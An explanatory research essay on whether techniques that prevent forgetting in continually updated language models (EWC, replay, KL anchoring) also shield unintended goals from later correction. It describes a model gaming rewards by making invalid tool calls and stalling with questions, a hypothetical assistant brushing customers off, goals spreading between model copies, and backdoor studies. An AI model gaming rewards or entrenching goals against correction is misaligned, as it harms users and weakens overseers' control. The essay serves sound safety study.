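# Do techniques against forgetting also preserve a model's misaligned goals?

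## Continual updating, forgetting and what would count as a preserved goal

Continual deployment is the practice of repeatedly updating a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, after its release. Developers of large language models have usually fixed the weights before release, so someone who uses a model in June gets the same network as someone who used it in March. But a fixed model becomes outdated, and training a new one from scratch is expensive. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of tens of millions of dollars for training one model on the scale of GPT-4.5. Training an existing model further is cheaper, but it tends to damage what the model learned earlier. Researchers have developed techniques to prevent this damage, which they designed to preserve skills. The same techniques might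 also protect a goal that the developer never intended, or might hinder such a goal from forming, depending largely on when the goal appears.

A software company might use an assistant to answer support tickets. Every weekend its developer trains it on the week's tickets, rewarding replies that closed a ticket and penalising replies that led the customer to write again. To keep the assistant from losing skills it had in the spring (reading error logs, writing database queries, answering in Portuguese), the developer includes some protection for them in each training run. By August the assistant has begun to discourage customers from writing again, because a customer who gives up doesn't reopen the ticket. The developer notices in October and wants to remove this behaviour but keep the skills.

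The example is invented, but at least one real product is updated much more often than weekly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a programming editor, retrains its coding model Composer on live use. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result for regressions, and can ship a new version every five hours. Jackson and colleagues mention the regression tests but no technique against forgetting. They report that live training produced two unwanted tendencies. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since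 it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected both tendencies by changing how it computed the reward. Neither amounts to a long-term goal, but both formed after release because of incentives that Cursor had overlooked.

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on later ones. It happens because the tasks share weights, so a change that helps with a new task also alters the network's calculations for earlier ones. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny language model, with two million weights, on four exercises with three-digit numbers, one after another: adding, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier exercises collapsed as the model learned each new one.

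In larger models the damage is patchier and easier to miss. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a model of four billion weights on medical exam questions and compared its answers on four unrelated tests before and after. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the overall score rose by only 0.05 percentage points. A developer who checked only the average would see almost no change. Interference can also build up from one update to the next in a model that is deployed for a long time, as *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out for updates that change all the weights at once.

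Researchers want a continually updated model to have both stability, which is how well it keeps what it learned earlier, and plasticity, which is how readily it learns something new. *From Weights to Features* (2026) points out that low forgetting alone isn't enough, because a model under strong enough constraints forgets little but can't learn new tasks.

The usual view is that a developer must give up some plasticity to gain stability, but Marek and colleagues think this depends on circumstances. In their view, a model with spare capacity can learn without forgetting if its training objective includes some reminder of the old data, and only a model near its capacity has to overwrite old information to store new information. If they are right, a developer might be able to change a model's goal while preserving its skills, provided that the reminder covers the skills but not the goal.

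An anti-forgetting technique is a training method that keeps new updates from erasing what a model learned earlier. Each of the following four holds the model to something saved, which can go by the name of anchor:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) saves the old weights and penalises changes to the ones that mattered most for earlier tasks.
- A replay buffer supplies examples of earlier tasks, stored or generated by the model, which the developer mixes into the new training data.
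- Parameter isolation freezes the weights that carry earlier learning and puts new learning into other weights.
- KL anchoring keeps a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and penalises the trained model for departing from the copy's output probabilities, usually by their KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another).

### Skills and goals

A skill is something a model can use for many outcomes. A goal is an outcome that a model's behaviour consistently works toward across situations. This definition describes behaviour and leaves open whether a model wants anything. The support assistant's Portuguese is a skill, because the assistant can use it either to give customers a refund or to put them off. Keeping customers from writing back would be a goal if the assistant did it in every language and every kind of ticket, and found another way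 to do it after the developer blocked the first. That goal would be misaligned, meaning that the developer did not intend it and would remove it if they found out about it.

The techniques have no place for this distinction. In outline, EWC, replay and KL anchoring all train the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \, D(\text{model}, \text{anchor})$$

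Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $D$ measures how poorly the model now matches the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets how much $D$ counts. In EWC, $D$ is a weighted distance between old and new weights. In replay it is the error on the old examples, and in KL anchoring it is the divergence between two sets of output probabilities. Parameter isolation needs no penalty, because frozen weights can't change. None of these methods records what purpose a weight, an example or a probability serves. If the saved model both answered in Portuguese and brushed customers off, losing either behavior raises $D$ to the extent that the loss affects what $D$ measures.

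Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) come close to a direct test in *Unforgotten Safety*, although they were worried about losing a disposition, the refusal of harmful requests, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken. They applied existing anti-forgetting techniques, treating refusal as the old task to be preserved. After plain fine-tuning on school mathematics, a safety-trained Llama 2 model with seven billion weights complied with 66.0% of harmful prompts. The figure was 44.8% with EWC and 0.5% with dark experience replay, a replay variant that stores the old model's raw output scores next to each example.

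Alssum and colleagues' harder test is more relevant to misaligned goals. They mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, one in ten, so that the new training pushed directly against refusal. After plain fine-tuning, the model complied with harmful requests 76.7% of the time. With dark experience replay and a buffer of only 250 safety examples, it complied 2.3% of the time. A developer trying to fix the support assistant would fear that an unwanted goal could survive corrective training in the same way, but the comparison is loose for two reasons. Refusal is a response to a recognisable kind of prompt, whereas a goal is an outcome that a model works toward across situations. Alssum and colleagues also stocked the buffer with refusals on purpose, which a developer who doesn't know about a goal would not do.

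Protection against forgetting could still help preserve an unknown goal if it spreads beyond its targets, and some evidence suggests that it does. In the same experiments, the model with dark experience replay also refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful, against 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues found a beneficial spread when they trained their largest model on a stance-detection task. The training lowered accuracy by 4.34 percentage points on four tests kept out of the replay data. Replay generated from four other tasks turned that loss into a gain of 1.07 points, while replay from a single task hardly helped. Those results concern skills in models of at most four billion weights, and they don't show whether a model would retain a goal in the same way.

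*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that continual-learning methods focus on retaining tasks and not on preserving alignment. That is true of their designers' aim, but the aim doesn't appear in the formulas. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the difficulty when it says that methods for continual alignment must reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything in a model's past as equally reusable. Someone outside the method has to judge how to weight those preferences.

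Whether a technique also preserves an unwanted behaviour depends on how much that behaviour relies on the same weights or outputs that the technique protects for a skill. If the assistant's brush-offs depend on the weights it uses for polite Portuguese, protecting the Portuguese will tend to protect the brush-offs too. EWC leaves the brush-offs free to change if they depend on weights that no protected skill needs.

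### When the goal formed

Suppose the developer of the support assistant saved an anchor on 1 May. The unwanted goal has three possible timings, each with different consequences.

The goal may have formed before that date, in the original training or in the first weeks of updates. If so, the anchor contains it, and the technique may protect it along with the skills. When the developer starts corrective training in October, the penalty works against the correction too, because it applies to any departure from the anchor, whether it repairs the model or damages it.

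If the goal formed in August, after the anchor, the model of 1 May doesn't have it, and acquiring it means moving away from the anchor. The technique may therefore make the goal harder to acquire, but this depends on overlap, just as protection does. If the old examples in a replay buffer include no ticket on which a brush-off would have been rewarded, the assistant can learn to brush customers off without doing any worse on those examples. The developer can return to the 1 May model, which lacks the goal, but would lose whatever else the assistant has learned since then.

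The remaining case is a goal that develops between two refreshes. A refresh replaces the anchor with a newer state of the model, and developers have a reason to do it because an old anchor also holds back wanted learning. Suppose a developer replaces a May anchor on 1 September, without noticing that the model had begun to learn a misaligned goal in August. The May anchor worked against that goal, if it had any effect. But whatever the model learned of the goal anyway is now part of the September anchor, and the technique may protect it. If Cursor had been saving anchors in this way, a copy made while Composer was still emitting broken tool calls would have contained that tendency.

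### Why goals might change during deployment

Goals that form after the anchor are a practical concern only if deployment changes a model's goals. The fullest case for expecting such changes is in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could happen.

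One problem is that developers lose control over generalisation, meaning what a model carries over from its training data to new situations. Before release, a company can choose its training environments and remove those that reward bad behaviour. After release, the model trains on whatever work it gets, with the objective of doing that work well. Subramani and colleagues draw an analogy with human jobs, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours and people in sales often get better at manipulation. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. Composer's broken tool calls fit the same pattern in a real product.

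Another pathway is reflection. An agent working on open-ended problems has to evaluate whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, and the post argues that it may come to question its higher-level motives too. It might find that being helpful and being honest conflict, and rank one above the other. It might also change its picture of the world in a way that unsettles its values, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did when his account of personal identity led him to doubt that special concern for one's own future makes sense. The expected result is what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. A continually updated model can keep such conclusions, which a model without memory would lose at the end of the conversation.

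In the last pathway, values spread between instances, the copies of a model that run at once. If copies share a memory bank or weight updates, a value that arises in one can reach the others. Subramani and colleagues adopt Alex Mallen's argument that values aimed at long-term influence would spread especially well, because a copy that holds them has a motive to pass them on. The pathways could also build on one another. For example, an agent might pick up a bad tendency from its work, turn it into a coherent goal by reflecting on it, and then pass that goal on to other copies.

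Most of this is argument by analogy, as the post acknowledges. It reports that several other researchers disagree with its account of what triggers value systematization, and it accepts that some of the changes would be desirable. It also expresses some hope that better training of a model's character before release will hold under later pressure. It describes current models as very weak continual learners and lists the study of realistic goal shifts as future work.

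Anti-forgetting techniques affect the three pathways differently. They act directly on job training that updates the weights, but they act on reflection only if its conclusions end up in the weights. A goal that spreads through a shared memory bank of text need not change any weights, so EWC and parameter isolation would have nothing to hold in place, and a KL penalty would apply only if the developer later trained on the behaviour the memory produced. If copies share weight updates instead, the same anchor constrains all of them. These effects also depend on how far the updates can move a model from its released state.

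### Stand-ins for goals

No published experiment appears to have followed a naturally formed long-term goal through continual deployment. No existing method measures goals directly, and the months of live updates that might produce such a goal happen inside companies. Researchers have instead tracked measurable unwanted behaviours as stand-ins for goals. Most of the relevant evidence comes from three of these behaviours, and each falls short of being a goal in ways that affect what researchers can infer from it.

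Learned bias is the simplest stand-in for a misaligned goal. For example, an image classifier may learn to rely on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, such as the background of a photograph. Like a misaligned goal, the bias is unintended, arises from ordinary training, and can stay hidden as long as the test data resemble the training data. But a classifier only assigns labels and doesn't work toward an outcome or switch methods when one fails. Experiments on bias can therefore show whether anti-forgetting techniques preserve an unwanted regularity, but they reveal little about whether those techniques preserve a goal.

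Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained on computer code with concealed security flaws, for example, may then give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Of the three, emergent misalignment is closest to a goal because it is so broad. Subramani and colleagues include it among the things that deployment data could set off, since it has many unexpected triggers. But a model can give harmful answers on many subjects without those answers serving any one outcome. Researchers also usually produce the effect with a short period of training on bad data, whereas a deployed model would more likely change over months of mostly ordinary work.

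A planted behaviour, or backdoor, is one that researchers deliberately train into a model so that it appears only on a particular cue. Ordinary testing misses it, as it would a concealed goal, but experimenters know exactly what they planted and can measure how much of it survives later training. However, a planted behaviour does not arise naturally, and it is usually inflexible, with one fixed response to one cue. These differences may matter most for how much the behaviour overlaps with the model's useful skills. A response tied to an odd phrase need not share much with those skills, whereas a goal that grew out of months of answering tickets would probably involve the same weights as answering tickets well. If so, protecting skills would do less to preserve a planted behaviour than to preserve such a goal, and experiments on backdoors would understate how well misaligned goals survive.

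## Elastic weight consolidation: penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the easiest of the four techniques to work through by hand, because its penalty acts on each weight separately. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They reasoned that because a large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well, a good setting for a new task probably lies close to the one that training found for the old task. EWC keeps the search near that old setting with a penalty that they compare to springs tying the weights to their old values, stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

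### The derivation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$, given the data. Suppose the data consist of an old part, $D_A$, and an independent new part, $D_B$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the new task with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior from the old task, which is how probable each setting of the weights is given the old data. This second term contains everything the old data can contribute, so a developer who had the term could discard the old data.

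Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues make two approximations. They first replace it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights $\theta^*$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is an upside-down parabola, so the penalty for leaving $\theta^*$ grows with the square of the distance. How steeply it grows depends on the curvature of the old task's loss. They measure this curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum but can be computed from first derivatives alone.

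The other approximation is to keep only the diagonal of that matrix. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or four quintillion numbers for a model with two billion weights, while the diagonal has one number per weight. The price is that EWC ignores any way in which two weights matter jointly. Reversing the signs leaves the quantity that EWC minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

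$F_i$ is the Fisher information for weight $i$, and $\lambda$ again sets how much the penalty counts.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Under ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. When changes to all weights were penalized equally, it kept more of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task while retaining the first. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly. In a harder test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games in turn and gave them one point for each game played at human level. Agents without EWC never scored above one. Agents with EWC learned several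 games, but did less well than ten separate networks would have.

If EWC penalized changes to all weights equally, it would preserve an unwanted goal as strongly as any skill. But it penalizes changes to some weights only weakly, and $F$, the estimate of each weight's importance, determines which ones.

### What the Fisher information measures

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition:

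$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old data}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \bigg|_{\theta = \theta^*} \right)^2 \right]$$

Elastic weight consolidation measures the importance of weight $i$ by how much a small change in it would alter the log-probability of an output $y$ that the old model would give for an input $x$ from the old data. The method squares this effect and averages it over many such inputs and outputs. A weight that hardly affects the model's outputs on those inputs gets a value near zero.

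The developer chooses the inputs, normally to represent the skills worth keeping. For the support assistant, the inputs might be error logs, database questions and messages in Portuguese. If the assistant brushes customers off only in billing disputes, and the sample contains none, the weights that matter only for brush-offs get little or no protection. But $F$ is defined using the model's own outputs. If the Portuguese messages are real tickets, and the assistant would brush off some of those customers, the weights that produce the brush-offs influence its outputs on the sample and receive high values of $F$.

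A cautious developer might try to avoid this by replacing the brush-offs in the sample with good replies. That can matter only in implementations that use the recorded answers instead of the model's own outputs, a common shortcut called the empirical Fisher. Even there, cleaning the answers could backfire. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, work out the shortcut for the last layer of a classifier, where the importance of the weights $w_k$ for answer $k$ is

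$$F_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[ (p_k - y_k)^2 \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k} \right)^2 \right]$$

$p_k$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$, $z_k$ is the raw score behind that probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others. When the model gives the recorded answer a probability near 1, the first factor is close to 0. When it gives a different answer a probability near 1, the factor is close to 1 for both that answer and the recorded one. Cleaned tickets on which the assistant would still brush the customer off could therefore produce some of the highest values of $F$, and the penalty would hold those weights where they are. Liu and Chang don't discuss this case, and the formula covers only one layer of a classifier, so someone would have to test this prediction. The underlying reason is general, though. $F$ measures how much a weight matters,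 and the penalty always pulls that weight toward its value in the old model.

Liu and Chang studied the opposite problem, that EWC gives weak protection to whatever a model has mastered because $F$ shrinks when the model is confidently right. They trained a vision-language model on four tasks in turn. Under ordinary EWC, the model lost 90.66% of what it had gained on one of them, judging statements about pairs of photographs. When they computed $F$ with the signs of the model's output scores reversed, which keeps the values large for confident correct answers, the loss fell to 27.48%. Ordinary EWC might likewise give weak protection to a goal that a model pursues with near certainty, and a change that better protects mastered skills could also better protect such a goal.

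These details also make $\lambda$ hard to compare between studies. Van de Ven tried five ways of computing $F$ on a small image benchmark, Split CIFAR-10. Final accuracy was 84.91% with the exact version and 83.38% with the one he believes is most common, against 69.53% without EWC. On an easier benchmark, the best results with these two versions were about equal, but that second version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) describes an EWC condition that used a default $\lambda$ of 20. The experimenters did not log the size of the penalty, so it is hard to know how strongly it constrained the weights.

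Common training algorithms already keep a running record of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports slightly better results in three continual-learning set-ups when this record replaces $F$ in EWC, which also saves a separate computation. But the developer then no longer chooses the inputs used to measure importance. They are whatever the model last trained on, which for the support assistant includes the tickets where brush-offs earned a reward.

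### Three weights

A small example shows what the penalty does to a goal. Three weights all stand at 1 in the old model, and $\lambda = 1$. New training adds a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ for a weight, which on its own would pull that weight to 0. With the penalty, the total loss for one weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}F(\theta - 1)^2$$

Setting the derivative, $\theta + F(\theta - 1)$, to zero gives a resting place of $\theta = F/(1+F)$.

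The first weight supports both a skill and the unwanted goal. The skill appears in the Fisher data, so $F = 10$ and the weight settles at 10/11, or about 0.91. The second weight supports only the goal, on inputs absent from the Fisher data, so $F = 0$ and the weight falls to 0. The third weight also supports only the goal, but the new training doesn't involve it, so it doesn't change.

| Weight | $F$ | Pull from new training | Ends at, without EWC | Ends at, with EWC |
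|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and goal | 10 | towards 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Goal only | 0 | towards 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal only | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |

EWC makes a difference only to the weight that the skill and the goal share. The part of the goal in the third weight also survives, but it would have survived without EWC, so a developer who found it intact after a year of updates couldn't conclude that EWC had preserved it.

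Real values of $F$ are less clear-cut. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on the game Breakout and added noise to its weights. Noise confined to directions that have no effect according to $F$ should have left the score unchanged, but it lowered the score as much as noise spread in inverse proportion to $F$, which also changes weights of some importance. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. Some weights with $F$ near zero will therefore still matter to the skill, and new training can change them freely.

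### Overlap and its condition

The same reasoning extends to any number of weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the unwanted behaviour, a loss that is low when the model shows the behaviour fully. An update $\Delta\theta$ then changes that loss by about

$$g \cdot \Delta\theta = \sum_i g_i \, \Delta\theta_i$$

and a positive total means that the behaviour is fading. If the new task pulls on weight $i$ with gradient $h_i$ and has curvature $a_i$ there, and interactions between weights are ignored, training under EWC moves the weight by

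$$\Delta\theta_i \approx -\frac{h_i}{a_i + \lambda F_i}$$

In the example $h_i$ and $a_i$ are both 1, so the first weight moves by −1/11. The penalty changes what happens to the behaviour only through weights that the behaviour depends on ($g_i \neq 0$), the new training pulls on ($h_i \neq 0$), and the protected skill depends on ($F_i \neq 0$). It therefore preserves the behaviour to the extent that the behaviour and the skill depend on the same weights.

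Kirkpatrick and colleagues offer a way to measure overlap between two tasks. They compute the Fisher information for each and scale both so that the entries sum to one. They then take one minus a squared distance between the two, and for diagonal matrices the result works out as

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{\hat{F}_{1,i} \, \hat{F}_{2,i}}$$

The overlap runs from 0, when the tasks depend on separate weights, to 1, when they depend on the same weights in the same proportions. If a goal depended equally on the three weights in the example and the skill only on the first, their overlap would be $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. In the scrambled-digit network, two tasks with very different scrambling had little overlap in the early layers but shared the layers near the output. A developer could use the same measure on a skill and an unwanted behaviour, but would need examples of the behaviour,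 which are hard to collect for a goal nobody has noticed.

Work on safety training provides some evidence on overlap in language models. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safe behaviour has its own directions in weight space. They compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, with up to seven billion weights, before and after safety training to find the main directions of change. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical skill, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much with less loss of skill. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. However, their study measured compliance with harmful requests, which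 is only a stand-in for a misaligned goal, and tested only for linear separation. If a misaligned goal is similarly entangled with the model's abilities, a Fisher computed only on skills will still assign importance to many of the weights the goal depends on.

The condition $g \cdot \Delta\theta$ is also only a first-order estimate. When training has fully established a behaviour, its loss is at a minimum and $g$ is close to zero. The change in loss is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i^{\text{goal}} \Delta\theta_i^2$, where $F^{\text{goal}}$ is the Fisher information computed on examples of the behaviour. Overlap matters in the same way, but the damage grows with the square of each weight's change, so small changes do little.

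*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty. It argues that training which at first avoids the weights that matter for safety won't keep avoiding them, because the curvature of the new task's loss bends training towards them. Under its assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly finds that harmless fine-tuning can break refusal even when no training examples directly oppose it, and that the Fisher information for safety shifts towards the later layers during such training. Both papers concern safety that a developer wants to keep. Applied to an unwanted goal, their findings suggest that the goal could erode over many updates even if the first updates barely touch the weights it depends on, and that Fisher information computed once may be a poor guide to which weights matter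 months later.

### Corrective training

Suppose the developer discovers the goal and trains against it, so that the pull toward 0 in the example now comes from this correction. The shared weight again stops at 0.91. If the developer strengthens the correction by a factor of $c$, the weight stops at $10/(c+10)$. A correction ten times as strong brings it down to 0.5, and one ninety times as strong brings it to 0.1. Between the original correction and the ninetyfold one, the penalty term, which estimates the damage to the skill, rises from about 0.04 to 4.05. The correction moves the second weight without resistance. It moves the third just as easily, but only if it includes inputs that ordinary training never touched.

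Resistance to correction can also build up over a long deployment, because EWC adds together the Fisher values of the tasks it protects. If the shared weight has served $n$ protected tasks, each with $F = 10$ and the same old value of 1, an ordinary correction moves it by only $1/(1+10n)$, which is 0.09 after one task and 0.005 after twenty. *NORACL* (2026) reproduces a derivation with the same form for a simple network of fixed size, where the proportion of new information that EWC lets in falls as a power of the number of tasks already learned. A correction that would have been easy in the first month could be very hard after two years of weekly updates. One variant, online EWC, lets old importance values decay, which would ease the problem but protect older skills less.

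*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) aims to protect general ability during safety training. It uses gradients on small datasets for reasoning, coding and truthfulness to estimate which directions in weight space matter for that ability, then keeps the safety training out of those directions. EWC penalizes changes to important weights, whereas this method blocks changes in the protected directions entirely. A correction that lies wholly outside those directions is not weakened. If the misaligned goal shares them, no amount of extra training pressure would help until the method's next periodic re-estimate of the directions.

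These results all apply to a goal that the old model already had. If the goal forms after the developer saves the anchor, the penalty works against it. For example, if a weight was 0 in May with $F = 10$, and training on the August tickets pulls it towards 1, it reaches only 0.09. When the developer trains against the goal in October, the May anchor helps to pull the weight back towards 0. A weight with $F = 0$ goes all the way to 1 in August, so a goal that forms under EWC will tend to build on weights that the protected skills don't need. A later correction can also change those weights most freely, as long as the developer hasn't recomputed $F$ and saved a new anchor since.

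### How far weights move in practice

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, measured how much weights change under different techniques. They trained a small network with three hidden layers on the five SplitMNIST tasks in turn, each of which is to tell two handwritten digits apart. From one task to the next, the weights changed by an average of 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, a replay method that uses stored examples to correct the direction of each update and doesn't penalize changes to weights. Under EWC, the last hidden layer changed most, by 5.63.

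In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues used A-GEM to train a larger image network, ResNet18, on five tasks with photographs. After the first task, they used the Fisher information to pick 200 neurons important for it, and picked another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons moved by 0.05 on average and those of the random neurons by 0.36. No penalty held the important neurons in place, so their stability must have another cause. The tasks mostly used different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two. Later training apparently exerted little pull on the neurons from the first task, as with the third weight in the example.

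Neither measurement tracked a goal, or even a proxy for one. The first supports the claim that EWC keeps a network closer to its old weights than replay does, which gives anything stored in those weights a better chance of surviving. But a small average doesn't show which weights moved, so a goal that depended on weights with low $F$ could disappear while the average stayed at 3.93. In the same study, ordinary planted behaviours did fade within a few tasks under another method that restrains change. The second measurement shows that important weights can stay put without any weight penalty. It is doubtful how far this applies to language models, because telling different pairs of objects apart involves separate tasks, unlike the entangled behaviours that Ponkshe and colleagues describe.

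A network's behaviour can also change while chosen parts of it stay fixed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising changes in selected internal features of a model during fine-tuning. It worked for one pass through the data. With further passes the misaligned behaviour gradually returned, even under strong penalties, and follow-up tests suggested that it returned through features the penalty didn't cover. EWC penalises changes to weights rather than features, but it could fail in the same way. A model could acquire an unwanted behaviour through changes to lightly penalised weights while the heavily penalised ones stayed in place. It could also lose an unwanted behaviour this way, if changes to the lightly penalised weights cancelled the effect of the protected ones.

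### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently applied EWC to language models, mostly to see whether it preserves skills. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all two billion weights of a model on Lithuanian web text. They computed $F$ on MMLU, a set of English exam questions, and tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to $10^{12}$. EWC reduced the loss of English ability on all seven of their benchmarks, although they had computed $F$ on only one. At high values of $\lambda$, the model kept the skill at school mathematics that it lost without EWC, but at the highest it hardly changed.

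The spread from one benchmark to seven suggests that the second weight in the example may not be typical of language models. The weights behind a behaviour that is absent from the Fisher data need not have $F = 0$, because they may also serve something that is present. However, the other six benchmarks also test knowledge and reasoning, so they probably overlap with exam questions more than a habit of putting customers off would. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for their choice of Fisher data, and they didn't compare EWC with other methods.

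How much EWC reduces new learning depends heavily on $\lambda$. *GAIN* (2026) reports a test of EWC on GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller language model, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained in place of the full network. Without EWC, the model improved by 24.3% on new domains and got 11.7% worse on earlier ones. With $\lambda = 10^3$, it improved by 24.1% on new domains and got only 3.3% worse on earlier ones. With $\lambda = 10^5$, it got 11.7% better on earlier domains, but its improvement on new ones dropped to 14.7%.

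The mild setting greatly reduced forgetting with almost no loss in new learning, which fits the view of Marek and colleagues that a model with spare capacity can retain old skills and still learn new ones well. This result may not carry over to corrective training, because a correction has to undo something in the old model, while a new domain mostly adds to it. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) also applies EWC to adapters. It reports an average accuracy of 76.39% on a sequence of language tasks with the model T5-large, against 75.01% for O-LoRA, a competing method. Like the other skill tests, it includes no unwanted behaviour to track.

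The safety experiments by Alssum and colleagues come closer, because EWC there protected a disposition, refusal. The results depended on the skill the model was learning. On school mathematics, the model learned almost as well as without EWC (23.8% of problems solved, against 24.8%) but lost much of its refusal. On programming, it complied with 8.7% of harmful requests, against 46.4% after plain fine-tuning, but solved only 8.5% of the problems, against 20.7%. One explanation is that programming needed more of the weights that EWC was holding in place for refusal. If so, the weights important for programming and refusal overlap strongly, and a developer who used EWC to protect programming might find refusal, or an unwanted disposition, similarly hard to change.

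Alssum and colleagues did not test EWC in their harder setting with harmful training examples, which would have come closest to a correction. They tested only their more balanced methods there. How strongly EWC makes a shared weight in a language model resist correction has therefore been calculated but not measured. Experiments that combine EWC with an unwanted pattern have mostly used learned bias in image classifiers.

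## Replay buffers: retraining on stored or self-generated examples

Replay leaves every weight free to change and penalizes only changes that worsen the model's answers to the examples in the buffer. What happens to an unwanted goal therefore depends largely on the stored answers and on who or what wrote them.

### The mixed loss

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of every training batch comes from the buffer $M$ and the rest from new data. Training then minimises

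$$L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error of the model's answer $f_\theta(x)$ against the target $y$. The old examples have weight $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ relative to the new data, which is 1/3 when a quarter of each batch is replay and 1 when half is.

A buffer of limited size also needs a rule for what to keep. A first-in-first-out buffer drops its oldest example whenever a new one arrives, and random overwriting drops one at random. Reservoir sampling stores the $n$-th example of a stream with probability $|M|/n$, where $|M|$ is the buffer size, and puts it in a random slot. This gives every example seen so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. Whatever the rule, training draws replay examples from the buffer at random.

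*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested replay at close to industrial scale. The researchers trained models of 99 million to 6 billion weights on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and kept the buffer on disk so it could grow almost without limit. After the German stage, the 560-million-weight model had a loss on English text of 4.20 without replay, 3.53 with 25% replay and 3.12 with 50%.

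Those figures somewhat overstate the benefit of replay, because the models with replay were already ahead when the English stage ended, possibly because the published algorithm also repeats earlier text within a stage. After that point, the 560-million-parameter model's English loss rose by 0.90 without replay, 0.63 with 25% replay and 0.57 with 50%. The largest model's rose by 0.10 with or without 25% replay, and by 0.07 with 50%. Abbes and colleagues report that 25% replay takes 1.33 times the computation per new token, and 50% takes twice the computation. They conclude that the first 25% is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that going up to 50% is not. Their work suggests that a developer trying to limit computation would use about 25% replay, though they measured languages and general knowledge, not unwanted behaviour.

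### Human-written answers

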